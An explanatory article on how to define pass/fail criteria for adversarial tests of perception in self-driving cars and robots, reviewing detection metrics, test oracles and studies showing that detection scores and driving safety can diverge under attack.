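# Pass and fail criteria for adversarial tests of perception in vehicles and robots

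## What is an adversarial test of a perception system?

In an adversarial test of a perception system, engineers deliberately disturb what a vehicle or robot senses and then check whether it still behaves acceptably. The perception system turns raw measurements from cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a description of the surroundings, including objects such as pedestrians, parked vans and red lights. The disturbance may be a sticker on a stop sign, a laser aimed at the LiDAR, or altered pixels in a digital image. Delivery robots and drones depend on perception much as self-driving cars do, and engineers can test them in the same way.

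Besides the disturbance, the test needs a safety objective, which states what the whole machine must avoid or maintain in operation, such as a minimum distance from people. A pass/fail rule turns that objective into a measurable limit for one test run. For example, the car must never come within one metre of the pedestrian dummy. Engineers also need a benign run, which is the same test without the attack, because a car that hits the dummy in both runs has a problem that the attack did not cause.

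### From the sensor to the brakes

When a pedestrian steps onto the road 40 metres ahead of an automated car, the camera records a grid of pixels and the LiDAR records a cloud of points, a few of which lie on the pedestrian's body. Neither recording identifies the pedestrian, so a detector, usually a neural network, converts the data into a list of boxes, each with a position, a class (pedestrian, cyclist, car) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Tracking links the boxes from successive frames into one moving object with an identity and an estimated velocity. Prediction extends that motion over the next few seconds. Planning uses the predicted paths to choose a trajectory for the car, in this case one that stops it before it reaches the pedestrian. Control converts the trajectory into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

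An error can shrink or grow as it passes through these stages. If the detector misses the pedestrian in a single frame, the tracker can often carry the object across the gap, and the planner receives the same information as before. A small error in velocity grows with the length of the prediction. If the estimated velocity is one metre per second too slow, the pedestrian's predicted position three seconds ahead is off by three metres.

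In *SoK*, a survey of research on attacks against the AI in automated driving, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) described this modular design as the predominant one in industry. They regarded end-to-end designs, in which a single network maps sensor data to driving decisions, as demonstrations only. Security researchers now test end-to-end systems too, and *AD²* (2026) reports attacks on two of them. An end-to-end system does not have to output a list of objects, and if it doesn't, the tester can judge only the driving.

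The chain is also a loop, because the car's movement changes the next image. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h when the pedestrian appears. If it brakes at once, at 5 metres per second squared, then two seconds later the pedestrian is about 22 metres away and the car has slowed to 14 km/h. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the car keeps its speed, the gap after two seconds is about 12 metres, and the pedestrian appears nearly twice as tall in the image as in the braking case. A larger figure is usually easier to detect, so the detector may well find the pedestrian at this point. But the car is now too close to stop in time, because it needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h at that rate of braking.

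In a closed-loop test, the machine's actions change what it senses next, as they do on the road. In an open-loop test, engineers replay recorded data, so the images come in the same order whether or not the car would have braked. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, note that replay lets a tester run many perception algorithms on the same recording. However, a replay cannot show whether a late detection came too late.

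### Faults, hard conditions and attackers

Perception fails for different reasons, which call for different tests. One reason is a fault, such as a loose camera cable or a software process that hangs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles, defines a fault as an abnormal condition in hardware or software that can cause a failure. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from such malfunctions.

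A car can also miss a pedestrian when all its parts are working, because the sun is low or the fog is thick. In the regulation, operational safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise without any fault. Examples include missed and false detections, rain, shadows and sunlight. The term also covers foreseeable misuse or errors by occupants and other road users.

A machine's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work, and it determines how much natural difficulty the machine must handle. The entry *operational design domain* in a web edition of an ISO vocabulary gives the example of a feature designed only for access-controlled freeways, in low-speed traffic and fair weather, on well-maintained road. If that feature failed in a snowstorm on a country lane, the failure would not show whether it works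 in the conditions it was designed for. The domain also matters in regulation. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft required manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

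An attacker differs from other causes of error by choosing both the error and when it happens. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of a hundred, and the camera takes twelve frames a second. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian for any given full second would be 0.01 to the twelfth power, or one in 10²⁴. The true chance is far higher because real misses cluster, since the same fog affects every frame. But an attacker does not have to wait for chance. A printed pattern that hides the pedestrian for one second before the crossing can be enough to cause a collision, and it would hardly change the detector's average over a year of driving.

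The choice of error matters just as much. A removal attack makes a real object disappear from the sensor data or from perception's output. A phantom object is one that perception reports when nothing is there. Shen and colleagues found that published attacks are aimed at different harms. Some hide the vehicle in front to cause a collision, others hide a stop sign to make the car break a traffic rule, and a few create a false obstacle or a permanent red light to leave the car stuck on the road.

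An adversarial attack can happen on a clear, dry day, well inside the operational design domain. A tester can estimate how often the machine will meet fog, but the frequency of an attack depends on whether somebody decides to carry it out. The tester therefore measures how reliably the attack works once somebody tries it.

Attacks can enter at three places, and they differ in what the attacker needs and what the machine receives:

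- An input-level attack changes the digital data after the sensor has recorded them and before the model reads them.
- A scene-level attack changes the physical surroundings, for example with a sticker or a printed sign, and the sensor then records the changed scene faithfully.
- A sensor-level attack interferes with the sensor or its signal, for example with laser light sent into a LiDAR, so that the measurement itself is wrong.

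### How researchers score a detector

Most published figures about perception come from a few accuracy measures that researchers developed to rank detectors. They all start by comparing the boxes the detector outputs with the true boxes, which usually come from human labelling.

The comparison usually measures how well two boxes agree by their intersection over union, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. For example, if a true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, the two share 80 × 200 = 16,000 square pixels and together cover 24,000, so their intersection over union is 0.67. If the error grows to 40 pixels, the intersection over union falls to 12,000 / 28,000, or 0.43.

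A threshold then separates hits from misses. *Continual Object Detection* (2022) gives 0.5 as a common value. At that threshold, the box with 0.67 is a hit, while the box with 0.43 leads to two errors. The predicted box counts as a false positive (a phantom), and the unmatched real pedestrian counts as a false negative (a miss). For a hit, *A novel method for object detection using deep learning and CAD models* (2021) also requires the right class and a confidence score above a set limit.

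Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are hits, and recall is the share of the real objects that the detector found:

precision = hits / (hits + phantoms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

Suppose a set of images contains four pedestrians and the detector outputs five boxes. The table lists the boxes from most to least confident, and each row shows the precision and recall for that box and all the boxes above it.

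| Confidence | Matches a real pedestrian? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

If the engineers accept every box, precision is 0.60 and recall is 0.75, with one of the four pedestrians missed. If they accept only boxes with a confidence above 0.8, they remove the false detections and precision rises to 1.00, but the detector misses two pedestrians and recall falls to 0.50. The same network's precision and recall can therefore change with the confidence threshold.

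Average precision does not depend on a single confidence limit because it covers all of them. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, as *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (2021) explains. In the example, each pedestrian the detector finds adds a quarter to recall, at precisions of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.75. The missed pedestrian adds nothing, so the average precision is 0.25 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75) = 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all classes. If the same detector had an average precision of 0.49 on cyclists, its mAP over the two classes would be 0.59.

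Even this number depends on conventions. *Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes* (2023) describes an older method, from the Pascal VOC image-recognition contest, that samples the curve at eleven equally spaced points of recall. That method gives 0.68 on the example above. Some benchmarks average over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which lowers the score of a detector whose boxes are slightly off, so an mAP is hard to interpret without its matching rule.

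### What counts as a missed object

In software engineering, a test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, gives this definition and traces the term to a 1978 work by William Howden. The paper also describes an ideal oracle, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer but which nobody can know except in trivial cases. A working oracle can therefore accept wrong behaviour or reject correct behaviour.

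In a perception test, the oracle is the whole procedure that produces the ground-truth boxes and matches the detector's boxes to them. Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects*, examined the choices in that procedure and concluded that no one can define true positives, false positives and false negatives fully objectively.

In one of his cases, the detector finds only the rear end of a truck ahead of the car. The tracking contest of nuScenes, a public driving dataset, accepts a match only if the centres of the detected and true boxes lie within 2 metres of each other on the ground. If the truck is 12 metres long and the detected part is 2 metres long, the centres are 5 metres apart, so the oracle records a missed truck and a phantom. But the detector correctly located the rear end, which is the part the car behind has to avoid.

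Other rules have similar effects. The nuScenes contest requires the predicted class to match the true class, so a cyclist detected in exactly the right place but labelled a pedestrian counts as missed. It counts every missed frame, although at a high frame rate a single gap may make no difference to the driving. It also ignores objects beyond a maximum range of 40 to 50 metres, depending on the class, so an attack that hid a car 60 metres away would not change the score.

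The matching rule can also be too generous. With a limit of 2 metres, a detection counts as a hit even if it places a pedestrian 1.9 metres further away than he is. A car programmed to stop one metre short of him would then collide with him. Hoss notes more generally that an accident can still follow a test with no misses and no phantoms, because the detector may have got the position or speed of a correctly matched object wrong.

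A pass/fail rule such as "the car never comes within one metre of the pedestrian" is also a test oracle. It applies to the car's path instead of the bounding boxes its perception system outputs, so the tester does not have to decide whether detecting half a truck counts as detecting the truck. Someone still has to choose the one-metre limit and measure the distance.

### Component-level and system-level results

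A component-level result measures the perception model alone, for example the share of frames in which it misses an object. A system-level result measures what the whole machine did, such as a collision or a rule violation. Shen and colleagues count a result as system-level only if the test includes the full chain from perception to control and runs in a closed loop, either with a real vehicle or in simulation. In the literature they surveyed, mostly published up to 2021, about nine in ten works reported component-level results and only about a quarter reported any system-level results. They attribute the imbalance to effort, since a component-level test needs neither a car nor a simulator.

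The "attack success rate", the share of trials in which an attack has its intended effect, can refer to either the component level or the system level. For example, a sticker might hide a stop sign in 80% of the frames in which the sign is visible, while the car fails to stop in two out of ten approaches. The attack success rate is then 80% at the component level and 20% at the system level.

*AD²* is an example of a system-level evaluation, which does not require deciding whether any single object was a hit or a miss. The researchers first ran each driving system without an attack and recorded a driving score, computed from traffic violations and the percentage of the route completed, with 100 as the ideal. They then repeated the drive under attack and reported the drop in score.

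Perception-level and system-level results can differ widely. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks caused misdetection rates above 70% but had no system-level effect.

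## Why does a detection score not show whether the vehicle is safe?

Whether a car hits a pedestrian depends on the information its planner had during the second or two when it could still react. A detection score averages over many frames, distances and objects, so a miss at that moment counts no more than a miss that had no effect on the driving. An attack can therefore lower the score sharply and leave the driving almost unchanged, or barely lower the score and cause a crash. Three studies published between 2021 and 2023 demonstrated both cases. Most of the detectors they used are now old, but experiments on newer driving systems have largely supported the finding and have shown conditions under which it does not hold.

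### Stop signs that the detector missed and the car obeyed

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested published scene-level attacks that hide a stop sign from a detector with a pattern printed on the sign. They chose the strongest known attacks on the fast single-stage detectors YOLO v2, v3 and v5 and on the slower Faster R-CNN. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites this study for misdetection rates above 70%.

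The researchers printed the signs at full size, stood them beside a real road and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres away down to 4 metres. They divided this approach into nine distance ranges and measured each detection rate on at least 400 frames. A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign. The simulator supplied a correct detection of the sign in every frame, and the researchers randomly deleted these detections at the rate at which the detector had missed the filmed sign at that distance. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from the driving system Baidu Apollo, and standard controllers for speed and steering. The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs per setting from different starting positions, and a run counted as a violation if the car passed the stop line.

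The attack success rate at the component level was 71.2% on YOLO v2, about 53% on YOLO v3, 41.0% on YOLO v5 and 5.2% on Faster R-CNN, but at the system level it was zero in every case.

The detection rates for YOLO v5 show how the car managed to stop:

| Distance to the sign | Normal sign detected | Attacked sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% |
| 35–40 m | 25.3% | 0% |
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% |
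| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% |
| 4–5 m | 100% | 91.2% |

With hard braking, the car needs about 20 metres to stop from 35 mph. The attack works well at 30 metres and beyond, where the car can miss the sign and still have room to stop, but mostly stops working by 25 metres. Wang and colleagues found that the tracker was always tracking the sign before the car reached the last point where it could brake in time. Once the sign is being tracked, an occasional missed detection makes no difference. Apollo's tracker, for example, drops an object only after six missed frames in a row. If the detector misses 11.8% of frames independently, the chance of it missing six given frames in a row is 0.118 to the sixth power, or about three in a million.

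The component-level figures also exaggerate the attacks' effect on the detectors. Each figure is a plain average over the nine distance ranges and counts every missed frame as a success, even where the detector would also have missed a normal sign. YOLO v2 missed the normal sign in every frame beyond 20 metres. Its miss rate for the normal sign, averaged the same way, is 66.4%, so the attack accounts for only about five percentage points of the 71.2%.

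The researchers then designed attacks around the whole vehicle instead of the detector alone. These attacks raised the violation rate by an average of about 70 percentage points across the combinations of attack and speed in which the car always stopped for a normal sign. The new attack on YOLO v5 had a lower component-level success rate (62.3%) than the earlier attack on YOLO v2 that caused no violations (71.2%), but the car still ran the stop line in all ten runs at 35 mph and in eight out of ten at 30 mph.

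The original result of zero violations depends on the car's settings. Wang and colleagues repeated the YOLO v5 test at 35 mph with gentler braking, at 3.4 metres per second squared instead of 6. The original attack then caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open driving system. This happened because gentler braking increases the stopping distance (the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration) from about 20 metres to about 36, and at 36 metres the detector finds even a normal sign in only a quarter of the frames.

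The zero is also specific to stop signs. In a test with pedestrians, an older attack that uses a pattern printed on a T-shirt caused collisions in about 47% of runs on average, without any redesign. The simulation may also have understated the danger, because it drew misses independently for each frame. Real misses cluster, and a tracker drops an object after many misses in a row. Wang and colleagues did not test a real vehicle, and they name tests on commercial systems as the next step.

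### Phantom objects beside the road

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, studied phantoms instead of missed signs. They attacked two detectors, Stereo R-CNN and DSGN, which locate objects in three dimensions from a pair of camera images. They passed the detections to a planner that had to find a path to a goal 15 metres ahead, in the same lane or an adjacent one. The test covered 600 real traffic scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset.

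Three measures describe the driving. The success rate is the share of scenes in which the planner finds any path at all. The collision rate is the share of those paths that hit something. The safe driving rate combines the two:

safe driving rate = success rate × (1 − collision rate)

The researchers used two attacks. The first, a perturbation attack, changes every pixel in the image by an amount too small for a person to notice. The second pastes a small patch into the images to imitate a poster at the scene. The table gives some of the results for a car that stays in its lane, with average precision for the objects that KITTI classes as easy.

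| Detector and attack | Average precision | Success rate | Collision rate | Safe driving rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGN, no attack | 70.9% | 96.5% | 0.7% | 95.8% |
| DSGN, weakest perturbation | 22.0% | 96.7% | 0.7% | 96.0% |
| Stereo R-CNN, no attack | 56.5% | 96.4% | 1.1% | 95.3% |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch ahead of the car | 47.8% | 57.5% | 4.7% | 54.7% |

The perturbation cut DSGN's average precision by more than two thirds but did not change the driving. The patch lowered Stereo R-CNN's average precision by less than nine points, but the safe driving rate fell by over 40 points.

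This happened because the perturbation made the detectors report many phantoms, objects that did not exist, but almost all of them were beside the road. Suppose a scene contains four cars and the detector finds all four, but also reports twelve phantoms on the verge. Precision falls from 1.00 to 0.25, but the planned path stays the same because it does not cross the verge. If the detector instead reports a single phantom in the middle of the lane, precision falls only to 0.80, but the vehicle's path appears blocked.

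Zhang and colleagues suspected that the phantoms gathered at the roadside because trees, fences and buildings have a more irregular texture than asphalt, so a small change to the pixels can more easily make the detector report an object there. To test this, they replaced the roadside texture in example images with the road's texture and applied the same attack. The roadside phantoms disappeared with both detectors.

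The patch, by contrast, produced a few phantoms confined to its own area, and their effect depended on whether that area lay in the car's way. Stereo R-CNN's safe driving rate was 74.4% when the patch was on the side the car was heading toward, compared with 90.1% when it was elsewhere, which is about the same as without an attack.

The patch's main effect was to keep the planner from finding a path, which happened in 42.5% of the scenes, compared with 3.6% without the attack. The share of all scenes that ended in a collision rose only from about 1% to about 3%. A car that finds no path may stop. That would meet a safety objective of not hitting anyone but violate one of not stopping without reason, so a tester would need separate pass/fail rules for the two objectives.

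The perturbation was also more harmful than the safe driving rate suggests. With DSGN's average precision pushed almost to zero, the collision rate for changes to the right lane rose from 1.7% to 3.6%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as barely a change, but the rate more than doubled. The safe driving rate hides the increase because the planner fails in many scenes anyway. Even with perfect detections, it produced a safe path in only 85.2% of changes to the right lane.

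The test was also simpler than driving. The planner worked out a path for each scene separately, and the car's movement never changed the next image. Shen and colleagues require a closed loop, so they would not count this as a system-level result. A tracker might have removed some of the phantoms or made them last longer.

### High scores before a collision

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, turned the problem round. They did not attack a detector. They searched for lists of detected objects that would earn an excellent score and still make the planner break a driving rule. As an optimisation problem:

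maximise α such that min r(τ) < 0, over all drives τ in T(α)

Here τ is one complete simulated drive. The function r(τ) measures how well the car followed a rule, for example by its distance to the nearest vehicle, and is negative if the car broke the rule. T(α) is the set of all drives in which perception scored above α, where 1 is a perfect score. The solution is the highest perception score at which a failure is still possible.

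Nobody can check every possible set of errors, so the researchers used a search that finds high-scoring sets that cause a collision but may miss higher-scoring ones. The search first hides one vehicle from the planner for the whole drive. If this causes a collision, it shortens the time the vehicle is hidden to about the shortest that still causes one. It then restores detections and adds small position errors at random, keeping each change that raises the detection score without preventing the collision.

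The score was the nuScenes detection score (NDS), half of which is mean average precision. The other half depends on how accurately the detector gives the position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes of the objects it finds. The researchers tested two planners. One chooses its path by numerical optimisation. The other follows a fixed path and adjusts its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a distance from the vehicle in front. The table shows the results of the search for the highest NDS.

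| Planner | Scenario | NDS | Missed detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-following | Follow a vehicle at constant speed | 0.81 | 148 of 475 |
| Path-following | Follow a vehicle that overtakes a parked one | 0.94 | 67 of 682 |
| Optimisation-based | Overtake a parked vehicle with oncoming traffic | 0.96 | 22 of 728 |
| Optimisation-based | Turn right at a T-junction | 0.97 | 27 of 627 |
| Optimisation-based | Turn left across oncoming traffic | 0.98 | 1 of 390 |

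Every row describes a drive that failed. For comparison, the researchers ran BEVFusion, which was then a leading detector combining camera and LiDAR, on recorded scenes from nuScenes. Most of the failed drives had higher detection scores than 99% of those scenes. In the left turn, the detector's simulated output missed the other vehicle once, and its average position error was six centimetres.

### Why one long gap is worse than many short ones

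In Sadeghi and colleagues' system, the tracker deletes an object it has not observed for one second. Suppose a car follows another vehicle for ten seconds, perception runs at ten frames a second, and the detector misses the vehicle in 20 of the 100 frames. Recall is 80% however the misses are arranged. If they fall on every fifth frame, no gap is longer than a tenth of a second, and the tracker keeps the vehicle throughout. If they come in one block, the gap lasts two seconds. The tracker deletes the vehicle halfway through, and for the next second the planner's input shows an empty lane. At 50 km/h the car covers 14 metres in that second.

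To reflect this, the researchers defined a second score, which subtracts a penalty for the longest unbroken gap:

NDS-t = (NDS + 1 − longest gap as a fraction of the track) / 2

If NDS is 0.90 in both versions of the example, NDS-t is 0.945 with scattered misses and 0.85 with a single block.

When the search maximised NDS-t, the better score, it still found failures in all five scenarios, but with fewer missed detections and larger errors in position and orientation. In the right turn, misses fell from 27 to 6, while the average position error rose from 2 to 14 centimetres. The errors clustered around the moments when the two vehicles were close together. Any score that averages over the whole drive can stay high despite a few errors at such moments.

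It is less clear how likely such errors are. The researchers built a statistical model of BEVFusion's usual mistakes and drew 100 random samples from it in each scenario, and none caused a collision. Small random changes to the harmful errors also tended to make the drive safe again, so the failures occupy small, isolated regions among the possible errors. But 100 samples cannot rule out a failure that occurs once in a thousand drives, and an attacker would not choose errors at random. However, the study did not show that a sticker or a laser could produce so precise a sequence of errors. The other vehicles also followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, which matters little in these scenarios but could matter in dense traffic.

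### How the rest of the system absorbs or amplifies an error

Tracking protects the planner from brief errors because it uses earlier frames as well as the current one. A common kind of tracker, based on a Kalman filter, predicts where each object should be in the next frame, then moves that estimate only part of the way towards the new measurement. A small, sudden shift in the measured position therefore has little effect. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) reports an example from cars that share sensor data, where an attacker shifted a vehicle's reported position very slightly and the position estimated by the victim's tracker hardly changed.

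A long tracker memory helps against removal attacks, but it can also make a phantom object last longer than the attack that created it. One tracker setting that Wang and colleagues tested accepts an object after four consecutive detections and drops it after 40 consecutive misses. An attack that creates a phantom for four frames could then leave it in the planner's input for another 40 frames, or two seconds at 20 frames a second.

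Trackers can also turn small position errors into large speed errors. If a detector places a vehicle 10 centimetres further forward in each frame, at ten frames a second, the tracker eventually adds one metre per second to its estimated speed. Each error alone would pass almost any matching rule. Sadeghi and colleagues noticed that their search had found errors of this kind, with a series of small shifts in the same period.

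Persistence also mattered on a newer driving system. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) put a pattern on the clothes of simulated pedestrians to make a car see a stop sign. With one pedestrian, the pattern biased the detector towards stop signs, but the car did not stop in any of ten runs. It also did not stop when two pedestrians stood still, each carrying half of the pattern. When the two walked alongside the car and stayed in its view, it came to a full stop in up to half of the runs.

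A perception error does not change how the vehicle drives if it does not affect the path the planner chooses, as with the roadside phantoms. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* describes a false cut-in, in which another vehicle seems to move into the lane ahead. In one case, the error passed through perception and prediction, but the phantom was far enough ahead that the planner did not treat it as an obstacle, and the car kept its speed. In another, the phantom appeared closer, and the car braked to 18 km/h. When the attack hid real vehicles, two simulated drives ended in collisions at 12 to 14 km/h.

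Simple rules outside the neural network can also stop an attack. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on three driving programs from a public competition in the CARLA simulator, using patches designed either to stop the car or to steer it out of its lane. The stopping patches worked on all three programs. The steering patches changed the direction that the network predicted, but the car stayed in its lane.

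Two of the programs, TCP and NEAT, compare the predicted path with the next GPS point on the route. If the two differ too much, the program steers towards the GPS point instead. When Wong and colleagues switched this rule off in TCP, the same patch made the car leave its lane. The car stayed in its lane when they switched the rule off in NEAT, probably because the steering controller also weakened the command. The rule replaces only the steering angle, which may explain why it did nothing against a false command to stop. A tester who measured only the network's output would have rated both attacks as successful.

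*AD²* points out that errors can cascade under attack in a closed loop, but an extra deviation can also hide a failure. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested models that take in images and language and output driving actions, and found that the effect of an attack depended on the model and the type of incident. In some cases, a car that was already driving badly avoided one kind of incident because the attack pushed it into another. The paper warns against reading this as an improvement in safety. Counts of cars leaving the road were also hard to interpret, because cars often left the road even without an attack.

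End-to-end systems, which Sadeghi and colleagues excluded, show a similar mismatch at the planner, between attack success rate and collision rate. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports a test on one recorded drive in which a patch with a random texture had a 100% attack success rate against one of four planners but did not change that planner's collision rate. A patch optimised to cause collisions had the same 100% success rate against all four planners, and it doubled the collision rate of two of them from 16.7% to 33.3%.

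### Is accuracy still useful for comparing detectors?

Engineers change perception software often and cannot run a full driving test after every change. A detection score gives them an easy regression test, which checks whether a new version has become worse at something the old version could do. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence in favour of detection scores.

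Researchers tested 16 LiDAR detectors in the same simulated car, driving each along 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic. They then calculated how strongly each detection measure correlated with the driving results across the 16 detectors. Correlations are given here without their signs, so 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship in either direction.

| Detection measure | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
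|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The measure in the last row runs the planner twice, once on the true objects and once on the detected ones, and compares the paths. It predicted the driving results less well than plain average precision did. A version of average precision that gives more weight to nearby objects predicted collisions best, at 0.96. This fits the stop-sign results, where only the misses before the braking point mattered. Computing the scores took about four minutes per detector, while the driving test took three days.

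These correlations do not contradict the attack studies. A generally weak detector misses more objects everywhere, including directly in front of the car, so both its score and the car's driving get worse. An attack can concentrate errors in one place or at one moment, and the average score then no longer reflects the errors that matter for safety. Schreier and colleagues tested no attacks, so their results do not support using the score to judge the effect of an attack.

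Even without attacks, the correlations probably overstate how well the score works as a regression test. Half of the 16 detectors were copies that had completed only half of their training, which the researchers included to get more varied behaviour. A score that separates half-trained detectors from fully trained ones may still be unable to rank two fully trained versions that differ by a point. A correlation of 0.85 also leaves more than a quarter of the variation in driving score unexplained. The researchers used only one planner, and they calculated the detection scores from the same drives that produced the collisions, whereas a regression test normally uses a fixed set of recordings.

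Comparisons of complete driving systems have given mixed results. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) examined scores that use recorded data to rate the planned path, not the detected objects. The distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving performance. A composite score from the NAVSIM benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance across eight systems, but the system ranked third on that score was only fifth in the closed-loop test.

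*iPad* (2025) comes closest to a regression test, because it compares 20 training stages of the same driving model. The overall score on recorded data rose and fell with closed-loop performance, but versions that did better on the collision-specific measures tended to drive worse. The researchers suggest that this is because the other road users in the recordings do not react to the car.

Engineers can use a detection score as a warning. If average precision drops sharply between two versions, they can investigate before spending three days on a driving test. An unchanged score is much weaker evidence that the vehicle still drives as safely. When a patch was placed at random in the image, Stereo R-CNN's average precision fell by only about three points, which a team might accept in exchange for a faster network, but the safe driving rate for a car keeping its lane fell from 95.3% to 80.1%.

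## How is a safety objective turned into a pass/fail rule?

A pass/fail rule begins with a hazard, a way the machine could do harm. For example, a car could hit someone crossing the road. The safety objective is then to keep a minimum distance from people. In a test with a pedestrian dummy, the measured quantity is the car's distance to the dummy, and the limit is one metre. The car fails if the distance drops below one metre at any time during the run.

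Small decisions about how to measure distance can change whether a test passes. If the tester measures from the centre of a car 4.5 metres long, the recorded distance is still more than two metres when the front bumper touches the dummy. The measurement must also come from a source that the attack cannot affect, such as the simulator's record of positions or satellite receivers on the car and the dummy. If the attack hides a pedestrian from the car, the car's own log contains no distance to that pedestrian, and the run looks harmless.

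Regulations set the limit for some objectives. For the rest, the tester has to choose a limit and justify it before the first run. The limit should allow for measurement error. If the positions are accurate to 10 centimetres, a recorded distance of 1.05 metres does not show that the car stayed at least a metre away. The steps are the same for other machines, but the measured quantity changes, for example to contact force for a robot arm.

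### Writing the rule as a function

A tester can write the rule as the function r that Sadeghi and colleagues used in their search, which is negative if the car broke the rule. For a minimum distance, r is the closest approach minus the limit:

r = smallest distance during the run − 1 m

If the car's closest approach to the dummy is 1.4 metres, r is 0.4 and the car passes. If the closest approach under attack is 0.7 metres, r is −0.3 and the car fails.

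For a stop sign, the quantity can be the distance from the front bumper to the stop line, counted as negative once the bumper is past the line. Then r is the smallest value of this distance up to when the car first stands still. A car that stops 0.8 metres before the line gets r = 0.8, and one that stops 0.5 metres past it gets r = −0.5. If the car never stops and the recording ends 30 metres past the line, r is −30. The negative sign is correct, but the magnitude depends only on when the recording ended. A car that stops 20 metres too early gets r = 20, so a high r does not always mean good driving.

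Minimum distance has a weakness that Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out: it ignores speed. A car that passes a pedestrian at 1.2 metres gets the same r at 5 km/h as at 50 km/h. A common alternative is time to collision, the time until two road users would meet if both kept their present speed:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

r = smallest time to collision during the run − limit

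If a car is 20 metres behind another and approaching it at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 2 seconds. With a limit of 1.5 seconds, r is 0.5 at that moment.

Time to collision can also mislead. Two cars driving five metres apart at 100 km/h have an infinite time to collision, because the gap is not closing, but the rear car will crash if the front one brakes. A car that creeps up to a queue at 1 metre per second has a time to collision of one second when it is a metre away, so it fails the 1.5-second limit without endangering anyone.

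*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) classes time to collision as a surrogate measure, which estimates risk rather than recording an actual violation. Its other examples include the braking needed to prevent a crash and the time between two road users passing the same point. A collision rule and a surrogate rule therefore need separate verdicts.

### Rules with deadlines

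Some objectives concern the order or timing of events. A car may have to slow down within three seconds of a pedestrian stepping out, or stay behind a line until it has stopped. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. Its basic statements have the form f(x) ≥ 0, where x stands for the recorded quantities, and its operators specify when a statement has to hold. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark with several objectives, describes two of these operators. G ("globally") means that a statement holds throughout a time interval, and F ("eventually") means that it holds at least once in the interval.

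Suppose a pedestrian steps out at time zero. For the next four seconds the car must stay at least a metre away, and within three seconds it must slow to 2 metres per second or less. With d for distance and v for speed, the rule is:

φ = G[0,4] (d − 1 ≥ 0) and F[0,3] (2 − v ≥ 0)

In both runs in the table, the car starts 32 metres from the pedestrian, travelling at 10 metres per second. In the benign run, the car brakes after one second. In the attacked run, it detects the pedestrian a second later and brakes equally hard.

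| Time | Distance, benign | Speed, benign | Distance, attacked | Speed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 32 m | 10 m/s | 32 m | 10 m/s |
| 1 s | 22 m | 10 m/s | 22 m | 10 m/s |
| 2 s | 14.5 m | 5 m/s | 12 m | 10 m/s |
| 3 s | 12 m | 0 m/s | 4.5 m | 5 m/s |
| 4 s | 12 m | 0 m/s | 2 m | 0 m/s |

The logic also gives a margin, which researchers call robustness. *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) lists the rules for calculating it. For G, the margin is the smallest value in the interval, because the condition must hold at every moment. For F, it is the largest value, because the condition only has to hold at one moment. When "and" joins two statements, the combined margin is the smaller of their two margins.

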